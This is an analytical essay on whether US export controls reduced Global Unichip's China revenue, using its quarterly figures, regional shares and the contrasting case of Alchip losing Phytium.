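GUC's quarterly revenue rose 35% after the Huawei rule of May 2020, from NT$2,927 million in the second quarter to NT$3,944 million in the fourth. Third-quarter revenue was NT$3,528 million, 45% higher than a year earlier (*Interim / Quarterly Report 2020*, 2020). All of the growth between the second and fourth quarters came from design work. According to GUC's year-end slides, design (NRE) revenue rose from NT$516 million to NT$1,946 million, while turnkey revenue fell from NT$2,168 million to NT$1,893 million.

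A ban on finished chips for Huawei could produce this pattern, but the timing fits poorly. Turnkey revenue had been falling since the first quarter, and chips already in production could ship until 14 September. Any lost Huawei orders would have reduced revenue mainly in the fourth quarter, when turnkey revenue fell by NT$194 million, or 9%. The lost orders could have been worth more than that if other customers bought more at the same time, but Huawei does not appear in GUC's slides.

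A forecast from before the rule is a better basis for comparison. In early 2020 Wei Chih-hao (魏志豪), a reporter for the Taiwanese financial news site Anue, wrote that GUC expected AI, 5G and high-performance computing to lift its results. Analysts thought the year could match 2018, when revenue was NT$13.46 billion. Revenue for 2020 was NT$13.57 billion, although earnings per share were NT$6.34, below the forecast of NT$7. In June 2021 Wei reported that GUC expected total revenue to grow by at least 10% that year and design revenue by 2–4%, because AI customers were finalising their chips sooner than planned. Total revenue grew by 11% and design revenue by 2%.

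After the next two rules, monthly revenue moved in opposite directions. The table uses GUC's monthly sales reports.

| Month | Around the October 2022 rule (NT$ million) | Around the October 2023 rule (NT$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| September | 2,108 | 2,325 |
| October | 2,423 | 2,128 |
| November | 2,542 | 1,979 |
| December | 3,118 | 2,208 |
| January | 2,087 | 1,738 |

GUC's revenue rose 48% from September to December 2022 and fell 25% from September 2023 to January 2024, but both results depend heavily on the months chosen. Extending the first comparison by one month, to January 2023, turns the rise into a fall. If the second comparison ends in December 2023, the fall is only 5%. The October 2023 rule also took effect on 17 November, after much of that year's decline, and revenue rose in December, the rule's first full month.

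Design fees account for much of this unevenness, because GUC often books them only when it completes a piece of work. Between September and November 2022, GUC's turnkey revenue stayed at about NT$1.7 billion a month, while NRE revenue rose from NT$272 million to NT$687 million. NRE revenue reached NT$2,441 million in the fourth quarter of 2022 and dropped to NT$1,486 million in the first quarter of 2023, according to GUC's *Interim / Quarterly Report 2023* (2023). In June 2024, GUC booked NT$1,682 million of NRE revenue, almost twice its turnkey revenue.

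These totals also include every region. China accounted for about 31% of revenue in 2023, so a 10% fall in sales there would have lowered the monthly total by about 3%, much less than its ordinary swings. A cancelled design may also not reduce chip deliveries until a year or more later, as the delay before GUC's first 7 nm chip sales suggests.

### China compared with the rest of the world

In October 2022, investors and analysts expected serious damage to the chip industry. TSMC's shares fell more than 7% in a day, their steepest drop since May 2021, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker Rout Engulfs TSMC, Samsung With $240 Billion Wiped Out* (2022). TrendForce's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on China* (2022) identified high-end computing chips as the hardest-hit market and warned that Chinese demand for servers might shrink. Neither report quantified GUC's exposure.

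GUC's annual revenue gives these warnings little support. Its China revenue grew 49% in 2022 and shrank by about 2% in 2023, the first full year under the rule. But growth in revenue from the rest of the world also fell by about 50 percentage points, from 65% to 15%, so the rule probably explains little of the slowdown in China.

The comparison assumes that sales to China and elsewhere would have slowed equally without the rule, and it relies on TradingView's unaudited regional figures. It could also miss a drop in new orders if GUC was still delivering older ones. GUC's contract liabilities, mostly advance payments, more than doubled during 2021, and the company recognized 88% of the opening balance as revenue that year. At the same rate, the larger balance would have supplied about NT$4.7 billion of revenue in 2022, about NT$2.6 billion more than in 2021. That increase equals 29% of GUC's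 revenue growth in 2022 and would have come entirely from payments made before the October rule. The accounts do not show how much of this money came from China.

The first nine months of 2024 are a more direct test of the October 2023 rule's effect. China accounted for 33% of revenue in that period, or about NT$697 million a month, up from NT$676 million in 2023. Monthly revenue from everywhere else fell by about 6%. Lower sales outside China therefore explain the company's weak totals in early 2024, unless TradingView's figure for 2023 is too low.

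A performance rule should affect new designs first, since a customer can abandon a planned chip more easily than one in production. Quartr reports that GUC's NRE revenue rose 25% to a record in 2024, while turnkey revenue fell 15%. Second-quarter NRE revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, and Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) Q2 2024 earnings summary* (2025) links the outlook for design revenue to nodes of 5 nm and below. Customers elsewhere could have replaced Chinese ones, so the record does not rule out lost Chinese designs. Any such losses would reduce chip sales mostly in 2025 and 2026.

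### TSMC's checks on Chinese AI chips

In November 2024, foreign media reported that the Commerce Department had ordered TSMC to stop supplying China with chips for AI servers. Wei wrote on 12 November that TSMC was reviewing Chinese customers' AI projects, especially large chips that used CoWoS, its technology for packaging processors and memory side by side. GUC's customers were exposed to the same checks because TSMC is GUC's only foundry.

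Estimates of the damage to TSMC varied widely. A foreign brokerage that Wei cited put Chinese AI server chips at about 1% of TSMC's revenue and named Sophgo, T-Head and MetaX among the customers. That figure excluded phone processors and driver-assistance chips. TrendForce's *US Is Reportedly Tightening Standards* (2024) gave a worst case in which TSMC would lose all its sales to Chinese customers, or 5–10% of revenue. GUC would have lost about a third of its revenue in the same case.

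Later the same month, the *Commercial Times* reported that new US restrictions would have a limited effect on GUC, which fits the brokerage's narrower definition. However, if Quartr's regional shares for the end of the year are quarterly, China revenue in the fourth quarter was at most about NT$2.05 billion, below its average of NT$2.09 billion a quarter from January to September.

How far below depends on Taiwan's share, which was 18% in 2021 but probably lower in 2024. TrendForce ranks Japan as GUC's third-largest market in the first nine months of 2024, with 15%, so Taiwan's share was no higher than that. Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) Q3 2024 earnings summary* (2025) puts Taiwan, China and the United States together at 70% of third-quarter revenue. If China and the United States kept their nine-month shares that quarter, Taiwan had 8%.

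| Assumed Taiwan share, fourth quarter of 2024 | China revenue in the quarter (NT$ million) | Change from the nine-month average | China revenue in 2024 (NT$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | about 1,570 | −25% | about 7,840 |
| 15% | about 1,140 | −45% | about 7,420 |

TSMC's checks could have caused some of this fall, but they are unlikely to have caused all of it. They began in early November, so they affected less than two-thirds of the quarter. To produce the whole fall, they would have had to cut sales to China by between two-fifths and three-quarters in those weeks, and GUC's Chinese clients reportedly bought few of the chips that TSMC was checking. Total revenue also shows no sign of a sudden stop. It was NT$1,837 million in November, up slightly from NT$1,764 million in September, with small increases in both NRE and turnkey revenue. NRE revenue for the whole quarter was 25% lower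 than in the third quarter, but it had been declining since its peak in the second.

So the claim of a limited effect is plausible for the rules the industry expected in November 2024. It is less convincing for the foundry presumption of January 2025, which also covers consumer chips at 16/14 nm or below, regardless of speed.

### Cloud orders in 2025 and 2026

The January 2025 rule did not stop GUC from growing. Revenue was NT$7,024 million in the first quarter of 2025, 17% higher than in the previous quarter, and fell to about NT$6.1 billion in the second. It rose to NT$11,448 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). It reached NT$18,755 million by the third quarter.

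Most of the recent growth came from one generation of chips. Quartr's *Global Unichip Q3 2026 earnings summary* reports that sales of 3 nm chips rose from NT$3.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to NT$22.6 billion in the same period of 2026, accounting for 86% of the company's revenue growth. Cloud products made up 83% of sales. Chen (2026) attributes rising demand for ASICs to cloud companies developing their own AI chips, in *MediaTek-Global Unichip tie-up talk puts TSMC's AI ASIC ecosystem on watch*. TechNews' *年增 103.72%！創意 6 月營收 49.29 億元，看好 ASIC 後市* (2026) reports that finished chips were 81% of GUC's revenue in June 2026, when the monthly total was twice that of a year earlier.

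Sales to China may have fallen, judging by the product figures. Sales outside the cloud category were NT$7.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If Chinese clients bought no cloud products, they would have had to account for 81% of those sales to match the NT$6.3 billion they spent in the same months of 2024. That share seems unlikely, because clients in Japan, Europe and the United States buy such chips too.

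However, that condition may be wrong, because GUC's cloud category includes mining chips, and some Chinese customers may buy those or older server chips. Sales of chips at 16 nm and older nodes rose 43%, to NT$9.7 billion. That is NT$2.0 billion more than all revenue outside the cloud category, so at least that much came from cloud products. Demand for the kind of chips that Chinese clients reportedly buy was growing across the company, so sales to China could have collapsed only if demand elsewhere was unusually strong.

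### Consumer demand, mining and Chinese substitutes

GUC's revenue fell by about a fifth in 2019, before any of the chip rules existed. In an early 2020 report, Wei attributes the fall to Bitcoin and the trade war, which supports the view that mining chips had inflated sales in the previous two years. Part of the growth after the Huawei rule may therefore have been a recovery from 2019, with new orders for 5G and AI chips adding to it. "Trade war" could cover tariffs as well as the first Huawei listing, and Wei does not separate them.

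Supply as well as demand constrained GUC in 2021. According to Wei, GUC's president told the shareholders' meeting in May 2022 that supply-chain limits had affected the company in 2021, and attributed its prospects to large international technology companies that were developing their own chips. Customers have a reason to pay in advance during a shortage, so the jump in contract liabilities is weak evidence that Chinese buyers were stockpiling ahead of new export rules.

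Apart from export controls, weaker consumer demand is the most plausible explanation for a recent fall in GUC's China sales. If purchases by Chinese clients fell 12% in 2025, as GUC's consumer revenue did, China revenue would have fallen by about NT$0.9 billion even without export controls. Storage demand may also have contributed, but GUC does not report storage revenue separately, so the size of any effect on its China sales is unknown.

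Substitution is harder to separate from the effect of the rules. A Chinese company that moves its design or manufacturing to a domestic supplier reduces GUC's revenue, and it may move because it fears that TSMC will one day refuse its order. DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA AI晶片難擋轉運中國 出口禁令反助本土晶片替代* (2026) reports that US export bans are helping Chinese chips replace foreign ones, and that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California were Chinese-owned. If GUC had customers like these, a fall in its China revenue could overstate the loss of Chinese business.

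### Alchip's loss of Phytium

Export controls had a clear effect on Alchip, a Taiwanese rival of GUC that also designs custom chips. In April 2021, the US Commerce Department added seven Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List, including the processor maker Tianjin Phytium Information Technology (Federal Register, 2021). Phytium had accounted for about 39% of Alchip's 2020 revenue, according to the Taipei Times (2021). That is about NT$2.8 billion of a total of NT$7.08 billion.

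Alchip halted shipments to Phytium and suspended planned production for it. The company estimated that this could lower its 2021 revenue by up to 25%, although it still expected growth of at least 20%. Alchip's shares fell 34% in four trading sessions, the Taipei Times reported, and two Taiwanese brokerages doubted that sales outside China would rise much in the near term.

Alchip stopped its work for Phytium while it was still asking its US lawyers whether the regulations covered its products, and it said it would obtain a US permit if necessary. The listing did not apply the foreign direct product rule to Phytium, and Phytium could continue to buy from TSMC, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Caixin's *US Adds 7 Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Export Ban List* (2021). A supplier may therefore give up more business than a rule requires. GUC could have turned away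 Chinese customers in the same way, and its accounts would not show the work it declined.

Most of Alchip's later growth came from outside China. Alchip reported that North America's share of its revenue rose from 14% in 2021 to 36% in the first three quarters of 2022. By late 2024 it expected only 10% of that year's revenue to come from China and told the *Commercial Times* that it saw no need to take unnecessary risks there. It has since moved most of its design staff and other design resources outside China, according to Quartr's *Alchip Technologies (3661) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

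Alchip's revenue has remained unsteady even though its Chinese business has shrunk. Revenue fell from US$318.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to US$132.4 million a year later, and Alchip's chief executive pointed to a delay in finalising one design. When a company gets most of its revenue from a few projects, a delay can reduce that revenue as much as a blacklisting can.

GUC's Chinese business was less concentrated than Alchip's when Phytium was added to the Entity List. No customer in any country supplied more than 11% of GUC's revenue in 2020 or 2021, so the listing of one customer would have cost it at most about that share of its sales. Alchip stood to lose 39% of its revenue, which was more than China's entire share of GUC's revenue in either year. Having many customers gives much less protection against a rule such as the foundry presumption, which can delay chips for many Chinese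 companies at once.
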